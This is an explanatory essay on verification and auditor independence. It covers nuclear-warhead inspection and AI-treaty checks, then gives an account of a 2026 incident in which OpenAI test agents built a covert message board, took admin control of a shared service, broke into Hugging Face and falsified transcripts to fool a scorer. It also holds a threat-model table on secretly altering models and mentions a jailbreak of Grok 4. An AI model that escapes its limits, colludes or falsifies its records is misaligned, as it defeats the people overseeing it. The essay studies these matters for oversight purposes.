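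The host, the state that owns the warhead, must be confident that the inspection device leaks nothing, even during a malfunction. The inspector must be confident that a "pass" comes from a true measurement and not from a hidden switch. Satisfying the host is called certification, and satisfying the inspector is called authentication. Kütt and Glaser (2019), in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, concluded that almost thirty years of research had not produced a device that met both demands.

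The two demands conflict most after the measurement. An inspector would like to take the device home and open it, but by then it may hold secrets. *Defining the Questions* (Hauck, MacArthur and colleagues, 2010), a paper from Los Alamos National Laboratory, assumes that the host, the party being inspected, will supply and handle the equipment, and that nothing that has recorded classified data will leave the host's country or go to the inspectors for analysis.

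### Ten units, five of them for dismantling

Engineers from both states can partly address this distrust by designing the device together, so that each side knows what every part is for. They can also test it on radioactive sources whose contents both sides know. Hauck and colleagues call complete functional testing the strongest form of authentication, where feasible. But such tests could miss a hidden switch, just as a black-box audit can miss a backdoor, because the testers don't know what triggers it.

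So the inspector also needs to look inside the equipment, and random selection allows this without exposing any secrets. The host presents several supposedly identical units. The inspector randomly picks one to use in the inspection and others to take home and dismantle. Those others have never been near a warhead, so the host can let the inspector keep them.

Suppose the inspector dismantles five of ten units, chosen at random. There are 252 ways to choose the five. If one unit is corrupt, 126 of those choices miss it, so the inspector finds it half the time. If five are corrupt, only one choice misses them all, so the inspector finds at least one with 251 of the 252 choices.

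A cheating host needs more than to escape notice, though. It also needs the inspector to use a corrupt unit on the warhead. If *k* of the ten are corrupt, and the inspector picks the unit for use at random from the five that remain, the chance of both is

`C(10 − k, 5) / 252 × k / 5`

| Corrupt units | Chance that dismantling finds at least one | Chance that the host succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10% |
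| 2 | 78% | 9% |
| 3 | 92% | 5% |
| 5 | 99.6% | 0.4% |

The host does best with a single corrupt unit. In that case, dismantling more units would make exposure more likely but wouldn't reduce the host's 10% chance of success, which depends only on how many units it must supply. A host that had to cheat at three inspections, each with a fresh set of ten, would succeed about once in a thousand attempts. These are poor odds for a state with a lot to lose from exposure.

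### Fire alarms and birthday cakes

The calculation assumes that the choice is random and that nobody swaps a unit afterwards. *Random selection as a confidence building tool* (2010) warns that people often treat the method as a "panacea", when its value depends on continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record of where each unit has been. Inspectors try to keep this record with cameras and seals that reveal tampering.

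Hauck and colleagues thought specialists had neglected the people in this process, and drew on research into stage magic. People often fail to notice a change to an object unless they are paying attention to it, and most overestimate how much they would notice. A host could swap a unit while a fire alarm, a medical emergency or a birthday cake distracted the inspectors.

The host could also influence which unit the inspector chooses, which magicians call forcing. It might put one unit within easy reach, keep the visit short, and mention that some of the others would take longer to set up. Each of these pressures could be genuine. People steered this way tend to invent reasons for their choice afterwards, so an inspector might sincerely report having chosen freely. If the host could force the choice every time, a single corrupt unit would succeed every time instead of once in ten.

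The paper's remedies include sealing each unit as soon as the inspector picks it, and limiting conversation between the two teams. Throwing dice to choose units would be a simple defence against forcing, but would not prevent a later swap.

### Trouble between friends

The UK and Norway began testing these ideas in 2007. They were the first nuclear-armed state and state without nuclear weapons to try to develop an information barrier together. In their main exercise, in June 2009, Norway played a nuclear-armed country called Torland, and British inspectors playing the part of "Luvania" monitored the dismantling of a mock weapon. The following year the UK played Torland for a preparatory visit.

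The UK-Norway Initiative (2010) described a process of building trust in an area with "significant technical and political challenges". *The United Kingdom Norway Initiative further research* explains that outsiders may enter a sensitive site only after the host has arranged to protect its secrets, a practice known as managed access. The host has good reason to protect them, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty also requires it to be careful. But managed access also lets the host decide where inspectors stand and what they can see, which is the kind of control needed to force a choice or perform sleight of hand.

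The partners built two prototype barriers. One detected cobalt-60, which stood in for the radioactive material in a warhead, and the other was designed to measure the ratio of two kinds of plutonium. They published the circuit diagrams and the software, but a circuit diagram doesn't show an inspector what is inside a purchased part. Kütt and Glaser include the result among the systems that depend on relatively complex hardware or software, because its processor was a modern commercial chip.

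A separate US-UK exercise in 2010 and 2011 ran into trouble over the checking itself. *Review of the U.S.-U.K. Warhead Monitored Dismantlement Exercise* (Hauck and Russell, 2016) describes how the fictional countries of Tachonia and Avalonia negotiated the equipment and procedures before a monitored dismantling. According to a summary from the Federation of American Scientists, *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*, confusion and friction soon followed because the teams had different expectations. The inspectors had not expected to have to justify some of their authentication tasks.

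The host's questions may have been reasonable, since each extra test could be an attempt to learn a secret. But an inspector who explains every test also tells the host what to prepare for. The participants were close allies playing roles, and real rivals would presumably find the process harder.

### A processor with 4,237 transistors

Random selection also depends on whoever dismantles a corrupt unit recognising it as corrupt. This is difficult with a modern processor, in which a hidden switch might occupy a few transistors among millions. If a supplier had put the same switch in all ten units, the five the inspector examined would match each other. The inspector would have no clean unit to compare them with, like someone who has only ever had Thompson's corrupt compiler.

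Most earlier teams said they wanted simple devices, but few built one. One American information barrier ran a version of DOS on a 1990s PC processor, and another used Windows XP for some tasks. Kütt and Glaser built theirs, called IBX II, around an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s. Its 6502 processor has 4,237 transistors, while a modern processor has billions.

The device compares an object with a template, a measurement already taken from a trusted reference object. A standard detector turns each gamma ray into a voltage pulse, and two circuit cards that the team designed pass the pulses to the Apple. The computer sorts 262,144 of them by energy into 256 channels, then merges these into twelve broad bins. It compares the count in each bin, *Mᵢ*, with the template's count, *Tᵢ*:

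`χ² = Σ (Mᵢ − Tᵢ)² / Tᵢ`

A small total means the two objects look alike. A real treaty would have to specify the largest total that counts as a pass, and the team chose 100 for the demonstration.

The test used cobalt-60 as the reference and made a false object by adding a weak source of caesium-137. In 150 measurements of each, the totals for the true and false objects were clearly distinct. At the radiation rate expected in a real inspection, one measurement would take two or three minutes. The program occupies about 4,000 bytes, which is small enough for both sides to read every instruction.

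Kütt and Glaser give two reasons to trust an old chip. First, it can do so little that it has hardly any room for a hidden switch or a backdoor. Second, a saboteur in the 1970s would have had to plan an attack on an inspection device that nobody had yet imagined, then hope the sabotage stayed undiscovered for more than forty years. Wheeler's advice to check a compiler with a much older one uses the same reasoning. The 6502 has also been unusually well scrutinized, since enthusiasts have photographed its circuits and built a working copy from separate transistors.

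The argument from age depends on when a particular chip was made, however, and factories still produce the 6502. A state could make a corrupt version and put it in an old-looking package. Kütt and Glaser suggest comparing each chip with the known layout under an X-ray microscope, or finding a way to confirm its age, but leave both for later work. Their circuit cards are also new, so age does not protect the parts on them. The device has measured small laboratory sources, but getting a host to allow it near a warhead would be a much larger step.

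### Proving that two warheads match without measuring either

The IBX II still has to record and store secret data. *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2014) proposed a way to avoid recording any secret data.

Physics World's *Nuclear-inspection protocol inspired by game of marbles* explains the idea with two cups. Alice wants to convince Bob that both cups hold the same number of marbles, *N*, without telling him the number. She privately puts 100 − *N* marbles in each of two buckets. Bob decides which cup she empties into which bucket, then counts the marbles in each bucket. If both contain 100, he learns nothing about *N*, because matching cups give that total whatever *N* is. If the cups hold different numbers, Alice could prepare a bucket to match each cup, but Bob will pair them the wrong way round half the time, so she would get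 through five rounds undetected only about 3% of the time.

In the warhead version, neutrons take the place of marbles and detectors the place of buckets. Each detector is a tube of gel containing tiny droplets. A fast neutron can turn a droplet into a visible bubble, which stays there to be counted, so the detector needs no electronics. The host knows how many bubbles the beam will produce behind each part of a genuine warhead. It secretly exposes each detector to neutrons beforehand, so that the total will come to an agreed number:

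`N(preload) + N(through the warhead) = N(max)`

N(max) is the count a detector would show with nothing in the beam. The inspector chooses which set of preloaded detectors goes behind the reference warhead and which goes behind the object under test. If the two objects match and the host has been honest, every detector ends up near N(max), with random scatter. The inspector learns nothing from the scatter either, because the preload varies at random in the same way.

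This partly resolves the conflict between certification and authentication. After a successful test, the detectors contain no secret information, so the inspector can count the bubbles and test the tubes.

The 2014 paper relied on computer simulations of a ball about 19 centimetres across, made of rings of tungsten, plastic and other ordinary materials. The simulated test detected when lead replaced the tungsten. *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser and Goldston, 2015) also shows results for a subtler case, in which 543 grams of tungsten, 7% of the total, is missing from one part of the outer ring. *Toward a Secure Inspection System for Nuclear Warhead Verification Without Information Barrier* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston) reports an earlier simulation in which counts from 60 to 65 detectors were enough to keep the chance of missing the lead substitution below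 1%, with a threshold that wrongly failed 5% of genuine objects.

*A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016) then tested the method with real neutrons. The stand-in for a warhead was a pattern of two-inch aluminium and steel cubes under a hood, with seven detectors behind it. The matching pattern gave counts that differed from N(max) by no more than chance would explain. The test detected three false patterns beyond reasonable doubt: one was a mirror image, and the others had a steel cube added or removed. When the team replaced one steel cube with an aluminium one, the result was less decisive, because a genuine object would produce a deviation that large about 1.3% of the time. The team recommends a stricter criterion or repeated tests for such cases.

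They also worked out how a host could best cheat. With ten objects, one of them the trusted reference warhead, the host would present nine fakes and nine sets of detectors preloaded to suit them. The fakes would pass if the inspector happened to assign the one honest set to the one real warhead, which has a 10% chance of happening. If noise has a 10% chance of hiding a mismatch in the remaining cases, the host escapes detection 19% of the time. A second independent round would reduce that to about 4%.

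Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories reviewed the 2014 proposal in *Zero Knowledge Protocol*. They thought the inspector's late choice was one of its most valuable parts, because it gives confidence even when the host controls the equipment. But they objected that the method shows only that the objects are the same. If every object, including the reference, were an empty container, all of them would pass. Inspectors could take the reference from a missile on active duty, where a state is unlikely to keep a dummy, but they would then have to guard it between inspections, so the method would depend on trust in custody instead of trust in electronics.

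Marleau and colleagues were also concerned about what happens when a test fails. Any count other than N(max) reveals part of the preload, and so part of the design. John Finney, a physicist at University College London, told Physics World that this was a "nice twist", since a host that cheats risks exposing its own secrets. An honest host that makes a mistake runs the same risk. If the container is slightly out of line, the inspector can see the edges of the parts inside. If the beam never comes on, the inspector sees the entire preload. For the same reason, the host can't safely let the inspector watch the system reject a fake, which is the most natural way to show that the system works.

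Shuffling the detectors before anyone counts them would hide where the differences lie, though perhaps not everything about them. Glaser and Goldston also suggest photographing the detectors without developing the film. The host could then examine the detectors in private before releasing them, and the inspector could later check them against the photographs to confirm the host had changed nothing.

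### Instruments for an AI treaty

Researchers who study possible treaties on AI have begun to borrow from this work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, considers how states could check each other's use of thousands of AI chips over several months. It describes three technical approaches and adds whistleblowers, interviews and spying as further sources of evidence.

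One of the three approaches relies on security features built into the AI chips. The paper says this approach faces severe challenges, including suppliers that one side doesn't trust. The other two use separate equipment. In one, network taps that both sides have vetted would copy the data passing between chips, so an analyst could compare it with the work the host declared. In the other, sensors such as power meters would estimate how much computing took place, while a small group of physically secured chips repeated samples of the declared work.

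Using separate equipment resembles the nuclear approach because it measures the host's chips from outside, without having to trust them. Baker and colleagues think states could eventually become confident in such checks, but they expect both the built-in features and the separate devices to remain open to evasion until substantial further research is done.

The measurement itself is harder to take than in the nuclear case. An owner of plutonium cannot stop it from giving off radiation. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out that inspectors at an AI data centre would find no physical traces that distinguish permitted computations from prohibited ones. A power meter can show roughly how much work the chips did, but it would give much the same reading whether they were training an honest model or one with a secret loyalty. To find out what the chips computed, someone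 has to analyse the data or repeat the work, and repeating it requires an AI chip that both sides trust.

The 6502, an old chip, is adequate for inspecting a warhead because the task only requires counting pulses and comparing twelve numbers. An old chip can't be used the same way for AI, because training a language model requires recent hardware, made when every government already had a motive to tamper with it.

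No one can inspect every transistor in a recent chip by hand. At one second per transistor, an inspector would finish a 6502 in about 70 minutes, but a chip with ten billion transistors would take more than 300 years. Software would have to compare the scanned chip with the design its makers published, and Baker and colleagues list how to do this as an open problem. Even if the two matched, someone would still have to review the design, just as someone has to review a compiler's source code even when the compiler matches it.

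Random selection transfers better to chips. If a host had tampered with 100 chips out of 10,000, inspectors who dismantled 300 at random would pick at least one of the altered chips about 95% of the time. But this helps only if they can recognize a tampered chip. Comparing the chips with each other might reveal tampering if only a few had been altered, but not if the factory had altered all 10,000 in the same way.

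States could instead avoid depending on any single supplier. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) applies this idea to hashes. It describes a way to track warheads using "dual-trust hash combiners", and its prototype includes GOST, a Russian standard. A combiner generally joins two hash functions so that the result stays secure if either one is sound, so each state needs to trust only the function it prefers. Parties to an AI treaty could identify model weights in the same way.

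The equivalent for chips would be to repeat the declared training on two machines, one from each side's suppliers, and accept the result only if their outputs match. Both would need to use arithmetic that gives identical results on different hardware, as Donaghy and colleagues achieved for a small model. A false pass would then require both machines to be corrupted in matching ways, as with Wheeler's two compilers.

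But, as with enclaves from several makers, a second machine adds a second place from which the host's weights could leak. The nuclear answer would be an information barrier. Both machines could sit in a sealed room on the host's territory, with nothing leaving it except "match" or "no match". Baker and colleagues call for small computing clusters that both parties can physically secure, which would be natural places to try this. The inspector would still need to know that the two suppliers were independent. If both sides' chips came from the same factory, one corrupt production line could defeat the arrangement.

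## Outside investigators and the July 2026 Hugging Face breach

Even with a sealed room and two independent suppliers, people have to decide what to inspect, read the results and report them. An incident at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 tested these steps. Outsiders tried to establish what the company's AI models had done, while the company held most of the evidence.

In early July 2026, OpenAI was running cybersecurity tests on tens of thousands of AI agents, which are models that work through long tasks by themselves using software tools. The agents were supposed to be isolated from each other, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages through a shared internal service. Between 11 and 13 July, about 700 of them helped break into the model library Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026)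 gives these figures. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They found that about 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never planned to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

Hugging Face detected the attack without OpenAI's help. Its *Security incident disclosure*, published on 16 July 2026, described an intrusion by an autonomous AI system but could not yet name the model. The company had its own log of more than 17,000 events. It brought in outside forensic specialists and reported the attack to law enforcement. Commercial AI models refused to analyse the log because it looked like hacking, so the company used an open model on its own machines.

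OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its own data. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the two companies compared notes on 20 July and found they were looking at the same stolen login details. OpenAI disclosed its role a day later.

### Warnings that staff saw

The agents had been misusing the shared service since spring, and people at OpenAI noticed several times:

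- **Late May.** An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of agents reaching the internet without permission.
- **27 June.** A security tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to a cybersecurity test whose agents were using a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.
- **5 July.** The agents had overloaded the shared service, and responders found that somebody had taken administrator control of it. They revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt the service, which also wiped the message board.
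- **7 July.** The tests resumed. By the following day the agents had a new message board.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders of the July response did not know about the message board or grasp why it mattered, although two groups of their colleagues had already seen such a board. The responders did roughly what a security team does after any break-in: close the hole, change the passwords and restart. This did not explain why agents on separate tests were cooperating.

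OpenAI also had a monitor that reads a model's chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes down as it works, and flags signs of trouble. The company used it on many training runs and most of its internal coding, but not on these tests. OpenAI says the version it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

The signs were easy to read. One agent wrote, "We're attacking third-party HF using leaked token, potentially outside intended scope." But OpenAI had by then used hindsight to improve its monitoring for this kind of behaviour, and the outside investigators' terms did not let them assess the company's safeguards. An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it, and on 27 June the staff who received one let the test continue.

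### What the investigators were given

OpenAI chose METR and Redwood and agreed terms with them on 29 July. It set the period they would examine (26 June to 13 July) and added one of their seven questions, whether the design of the test had contributed to the behaviour. The terms excluded the events of May, the safeguards, the extent of the security damage, and OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes. They also excluded the agents' later attack on OpenAI's systems, which continued until 19 July.

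METR had just published its view that a full investigation should find out whether particular training runs had caused the behaviour and whether the developer's fixes would work. That could take weeks or months, The Decoder reported. The team at OpenAI had two days at first and six in the end.

METR took no fee, but the investigators accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, apart from a general description of the scope and terms, and limited them to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. In return, the report opens with a statement that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. This is useful because readers can learn whether the investigators objected to the removals, even though they can't see what was removed.

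The investigators worked from two kinds of record that OpenAI supplied. One was a copy of the message board, with 1.2 million entries that made up more than 70,000 messages and files. The other was a set of transcripts, each recording what one agent did and thought.

The investigators first received about 80 transcripts, and then about 200 more. To check how much these covered, they took 15 messages about the Hugging Face attack from the board and looked for the agents that had written them, but found only three. OpenAI repeated the exercise with a larger sample and concluded that the transcripts held about 30% of the relevant activity. It then invited the investigators back and provided about 1,200 transcripts, some of them duplicates, chosen by a simple search that the investigators could understand. The final set had about 1,300 transcripts.

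Comparing the two records exposed a large gap. OpenAI deserves credit for filling it, but it could have chosen not to. On 3 August the investigators had proposed a broader set of data, and OpenAI had preferred to go ahead without it because collecting it would take too long. If OpenAI had kept to that decision, the published report would have been based on less than a third of the activity.

### What they could confirm

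With the larger set, Wijk and colleagues tried to trace 100 random messages. They found the exact action that produced each of 93 messages and probably identified the agent behind another six. They concluded that their transcripts captured a little over 90% of the activity on the board. Some of the rest was lost when the agents' virtual computers were reset.

This is good evidence against an accidental gap but weaker evidence against a deliberate one, because the two records would still fit together if a company deleted both an agent's transcript and its messages. The investigators had no direct access to OpenAI's systems and could not question the research model, which the company had locked away. They relied on OpenAI's word that nobody had edited the transcripts, though they saw no sign that anyone had.

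The agents could also have changed the evidence. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator control of the system that stored it. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had altered the board much, but couldn't rule it out.

The investigators could check the transcripts against one report from outside OpenAI. Hugging Face said it had cut off the intruders on 13 July, and the transcripts matched that date. Comparing the transcripts with Hugging Face's whole log would be a much stronger test, because OpenAI never controlled that log.

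The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the team gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The team said they could not rule out that the model had misled them.

### Where the accounts differ

OpenAI and the investigators both published on 26 August. The investigators had not seen OpenAI's report, and their terms did not cover checking its claims.

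| Question | OpenAI's account | The investigators' account |
|---|---|---|
| Why did the agents attack Hugging Face? | To find solutions to the test | Mainly to learn how the test was scored |
| Did they falsify records of their actions? | They tried, but no attempt that OpenAI observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see | At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained false entries |
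| Did they try to deceive people? | Little evidence of attempts to thwart human reviewers | They aimed the false entries at the automatic scorer, but some also attached innocent descriptions to malicious changes |
| Should OpenAI have acted sooner? | Early signs "should have" or "could have" led to an earlier response, depending on the document | Outside their terms |

The investigators explain the agents' motive better than OpenAI's first disclosure, which said that the agents wanted the test solutions (OpenAI, 2026). The investigators found that, within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the answers. The agents believed that the scorer would also check whether they had used the permitted method, so they wanted to learn how to fool it. OpenAI gives much the same explanation in its August summary, although its technical report still describes the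 attack as an attempt to steal solutions. The agents were mistaken, because OpenAI's version of the test did not check which method they used. The difference in motive matters to anyone who relies on automatic checks, because these agents were trying to defeat the check.

The disagreement over falsified records is harder to resolve. Some agents had found a way to make a transcript show one command while they ran another. Wijk and colleagues found this in the transcripts they were using, which they thought were the kind a scorer would read. The cases they found were all small, obvious experiments, but they acknowledged that careful tampering would be harder to notice. OpenAI may have meant different logs, or only the attempts it had found.

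OpenAI used "should" in its short public summary but the milder "could" in its technical report, so it admitted a fault only in the summary. It prepared the technical report with help from CrowdStrike, a security company it had retained to assist its lawyers.

In September, Fortune (2026) reported another episode, involving a German wiki, that OpenAI had apparently not disclosed. That month, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) published a letter to the company. According to the letter, researchers had discovered nearly 20,000 posts, and the agents' activity might have been broader than OpenAI had acknowledged. The letter also included a complaint that OpenAI had dictated the terms of the audit and provided only one week of data.

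The official period was almost three weeks long, but the complaint is fair in practice because nearly every transcript dated from 7 July or later. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, told Fortune that such terms made a genuinely independent investigation impossible. That goes a little too far, since the investigators contradicted OpenAI's account of the motive, found falsified records and published both findings. They were much less independent on the question of what the company itself had done wrong.

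### Two lessons that compete

One lesson is that the agents wrote honestly about what they were doing and people misread it. The agents described their plans openly in their chains of thought, even when they planned to deceive the scorer, and left thousands of plain messages on the board. Staff saw some of this activity from late May but treated it as a routine security matter. On this view, developers should read more of what their models write, and read it sooner.

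Some agents falsified the list of their actions. But they did not seem interested in disguising their reasoning, and a search of the transcripts found no evidence that they tried. Wijk and colleagues weren't sure why, but suggested that OpenAI's practice of not training models on their chains of thought might be part of the reason. A model with a secret loyalty might behave differently, especially if its controller had trained it to keep the loyalty out of its written reasoning.

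The other lesson is that the investigators depended on records kept by the company they were investigating. Fixing this would require someone outside the company to keep copies of the records, and investigators to have the power to demand what they need. This dependence also weakens the first lesson, because the outside team was not allowed to examine the missed warnings, and almost everything known about them comes from OpenAI. The company's account is believable partly because it is embarrassing, but a company can admit some mistakes and omit others.

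How far OpenAI's records can be trusted depends on who is under suspicion. OpenAI had good reason to find out what its models had done, so its records are useful evidence about them. If the question is whether OpenAI behaved responsibly, or whether a controller deliberately gave the models their aims, the records are weaker evidence because they come from the party under suspicion. Hugging Face's log was valuable in either case because OpenAI had no part in producing it.

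### Shapiro's guardians of trust

In 1987 the sociologist Susan Shapiro analysed this difficulty in *The Social Control of Impersonal Trust*. People often rely on strangers, such as pension fund managers, whose work they can't watch or judge. They have no personal ties that might keep these strangers honest, so societies create guardians of trust. Licensing boards decide who may do the work, auditors examine it, and insurers pay if it goes wrong.

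Shapiro argued that these arrangements move the trust to somebody else. A saver who can't judge a fund manager usually can't judge the manager's auditor either. A licence is worth little if the board that grants it is careless or corrupt, and an insurance policy depends on an insurer that is willing and able to pay. Insurance can also make people less careful, since someone else will bear the loss. Guardians hold positions of trust themselves, which creates new opportunities for abuse. When one fails, people tend to appoint another to watch over it, and then they have to trust the new one too.

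This is the same regress that arises when tools are used to check other tools, except that here the checkers are people. Whether a particular developer can corrupt a particular auditor depends largely on who chooses the auditor, who pays them, and who can dismiss them.

A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that these details matter a great deal. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that the auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors reported far more truthfully, and the factories then polluted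 less. The researchers changed several things at once, so the result doesn't show which mattered most. Measurements are also harder to repeat inside an AI company than at a factory chimney.

By this standard, the METR and Redwood investigation was partly independent. OpenAI did not pay the investigators a fee, but it picked them and could have declined to invite them back. Wijk and colleagues disclosed that METR's work relies on good relationships with AI companies, and that they worried about discouraging developers from inviting investigators in future. These concerns affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stood by their conclusions. Their candid disclosure shows how a company can influence an auditor without asking for anything.

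### The remedies of 2026

On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others, and that OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match the commitment. An embedded evaluator could see records as they are made, before anyone has time to select or edit them. One working at OpenAI in June might have heard about the alert on the 27th and asked why the test was still running.

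The weakness is that these pledges are voluntary, so presumably each company picks its own evaluators and could send them away without breaking any law. Payment is easier to settle, because evaluators could refuse fees, as METR does, or a charity or a fund shared by several companies could pay them. But evaluators who can lose access at any time still have the same reason to be tactful as METR had. A fixed term would help, as would a promise to publish the reason for any early departure.

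The White House accord of 29 September has a similar problem. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it with President Trump, and it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, as the Associated Press and Forbes reported. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so a company that chose a friendly auditor or replaced a critical one might be embarrassed but would face no legal penalty under it. The board committee could help if outside directors hired the auditor, approved the fee and had to agree to any dismissal, but the public would then have to trust whoever appointed those directors.

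OpenAI already has a guardian of this kind, the Safety and Security Committee of its foundation's board, which oversees the company's safety practices. OpenAI says its response to the breach went through its established safety governance. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that opposed the company's restructuring, calls the incident the most significant test of that system so far. The committee did not prevent the missed warnings and may not have heard about them, since the company's incident leaders hadn't understood the message board.

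State law could make outside audits mandatory, which is the approach Illinois's SB 315 takes. But unless a statute has someone else choose the auditor, the developer will normally choose and pay the firm, and can pick another next time. Audits were also legally required in Gujarat, and before the experiment most auditors there gave factory owners the results they wanted.

California's AB 1405 centres on a public register of AI auditors. In Shapiro's terms this is a licence, and it gives the state some say over who audits. If the state can strike auditors off for misconduct, they have something to fear besides losing a client. A register alone does not stop a developer from choosing the most lenient auditor on it or paying that auditor directly. The Gujarat experiment suggests a further step, in which the state picks auditors from the register at random and pays them from a fund that all developers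 contribute to.

None of these measures would necessarily let an investigator demand evidence after an incident. Arnold and Llerena, two experts quoted by Common Dreams, want a federal body that can compel documents and testimony and examine the systems involved. They say that, as far as they know, everyone who examined the breach did so with OpenAI's consent. This is true of the evidence inside OpenAI, but Hugging Face investigated its own side without asking anyone's permission.

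Under their proposal, the government would choose and pay the investigators and could dismiss them. This would suit an inquiry into a company, but it would work poorly if the government itself were suspected, for instance, of having a model secretly retrained to favour it. The officials under suspicion could influence the investigators, the register of auditors and whoever the president names to oversee the accord. Investigators would need evidence that the government doesn't control, just as OpenAI didn't control Hugging Face's log.

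## Checking a developer's promise not to alter its model secretly

A secret change to a model may leave no evidence outside the developer's own computers, whereas the Hugging Face breach left a log on the machines of a company that OpenAI didn't control. If a developer retrains its chatbot to favour somebody, customers see only answers that look much like the earlier ones.

Suppose a developer promises that its public model follows a published statement of how it should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's constitution for Claude, and that the model serves no hidden principal. Anyone with an account can partly test whether the model follows the statement by asking the model questions and comparing its answers with the text. Testing for a hidden principal is harder, because the model might serve one only in conversations that nobody has tried.

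### From the published text to the public report

The promise can fail at seven points. The last column of the table gives a judgement about what the developer's leaders, a state or the AI itself could do at each point, not an allegation that any of them has done it.

| Link | Claim | Evidence | Trusted base | Who could reach it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published text | It lists every commitment, with no private additions | Dated copies that outsiders keep | The archive, and staff who would know of additions | Leaders write it. A state could order additions and forbid the company to mention them. An AI could leave a loophole if it helps with the drafting. |
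| Training data and instructions | The developer used only what it declared, and aimed at the published text | Signed records of where each item came from; samples that auditors read | The record system, the data filters and the readers | Leaders can order changes. A state could recruit staff or plant text on the web. An AI could tamper if it writes or filters data. |
| Training run | The declared data and recipe produced these weights | Saved copies of the weights; steps that an outsider repeats | The arithmetic software, the chips and the record-keepers | Leaders control the run. A state could work through staff or chip suppliers. An AI could tamper if it manages the run. |
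| Tested weights | Tests would have found a hidden loyalty | Black-box and white-box audits | The auditors, their tools and any AI judges | Leaders decide what auditors see. A state could press the auditors. An AI could behave well when it recognises a test. |
| Deployed weights | Customers use the weights that auditors tested | Regular comparison of hashes | The hashing software, and whoever holds the reference hash | Leaders can order a swap. A state could order one or hack in. An AI could make one if it has access to deployment. |
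| Running software | The compiled program and standing instructions are the declared ones | Attestation; reproducible builds | The chip maker, and everyone able to open the machine | Leaders own or rent the machines. A state could press the chip maker. An AI could alter the software if it writes it. |
| Reports to the public | The developer reports every change and incident that matters | Reviewers who see the full text; staff who speak up | The reviewers, the records and the law that protects staff | Leaders decide what to publish. A state could impose secrecy. An AI could mislead if it summarises the records. |

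The promise holds only if all seven claims are true, so somebody who wants to break it can choose whichever claim is easiest to violate. For example, a developer could replay its training for auditors, pass every test, and then add one paragraph to the standing instructions. In *AI Integrity*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (a US think tank), Banerjee and Aarne (2026) point out that a malicious instruction could contain the password for a backdoor. The paragraph and the weights might then each look harmless when examined separately.

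The developer's leaders can use their authority to access every link in the chain. A foreign government has to hack the developer or recruit an insider, while the developer's own government may be able to order access. The AI can access a link when the developer has handed over the work there, so it can access more links as the developer automates more work.

The other six safeguards depend on the developer publishing the text that tells the model how to behave, even though publication looks like the weakest of the seven. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper by Kwon and colleagues, distinguishes secret loyalties from overt ones. If a published text told the model to favour the company's owner, customers and regulators could object, and the paper suggests that public scrutiny and market pressure might handle such cases. Once a developer has published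 a clear text, it can secretly favour someone only by breaking its word. If the text only asks the model to act responsibly, outsiders have almost nothing to compare the model's behaviour with.

Banerjee and Aarne want a security standard to cover two further kinds of proof. One would show users which model version they are using and what standing instructions it has. Attestation hardware can already do some of this. The other would show that the developer trained the model on a particular published text, which is much further off because it depends on verifying the training run.

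### Grok 4 and Elon Musk's opinions

In July 2025, outsiders caught Grok 4, a deployed model, consulting Elon Musk's views on some politically sensitive questions, which is close to what the promise forbids. Users could see this because Grok displayed its searches. According to the summary of the position paper that its authors posted on LessWrong, Musk's company xAI acknowledged this as unintended behaviour that came from the model's knowledge of its own origins.

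A model with no settled answer to a question, but with information that it belongs to xAI, might well look up what xAI's owner thinks. If that is what happened, the model followed one man's views in a way its users had not been told to expect, even though nobody tampered with any of the seven links.

Outsiders could see the behaviour but not the training data and instructions that would confirm xAI's explanation. A tester might have learned more by telling the model that another company had made it, then asking the same questions. If the model looked up Musk because it identified xAI as its maker, it should then look up the new owner or nobody at all. If somebody had trained it to defer to Musk, it would probably still look him up. The test is only suggestive, since a model might ignore what it was told about its origins.

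Banerjee describes another undisclosed behaviour in Grok 4, which also seems to have been an accident. A security researcher who calls himself Pliny the Liberator had posted many jailbreaks, prompts that defeat a model's safety rules, on the social network X. Grok 4 had trained on data from X, and a prompt invoking his name was enough to make it drop its safety rules. Because such accidents happen, a company caught with a deliberate loyalty in its model can give the same explanation xAI gave, and people without the training records have no good way to tell whether the loyalty was an accident.

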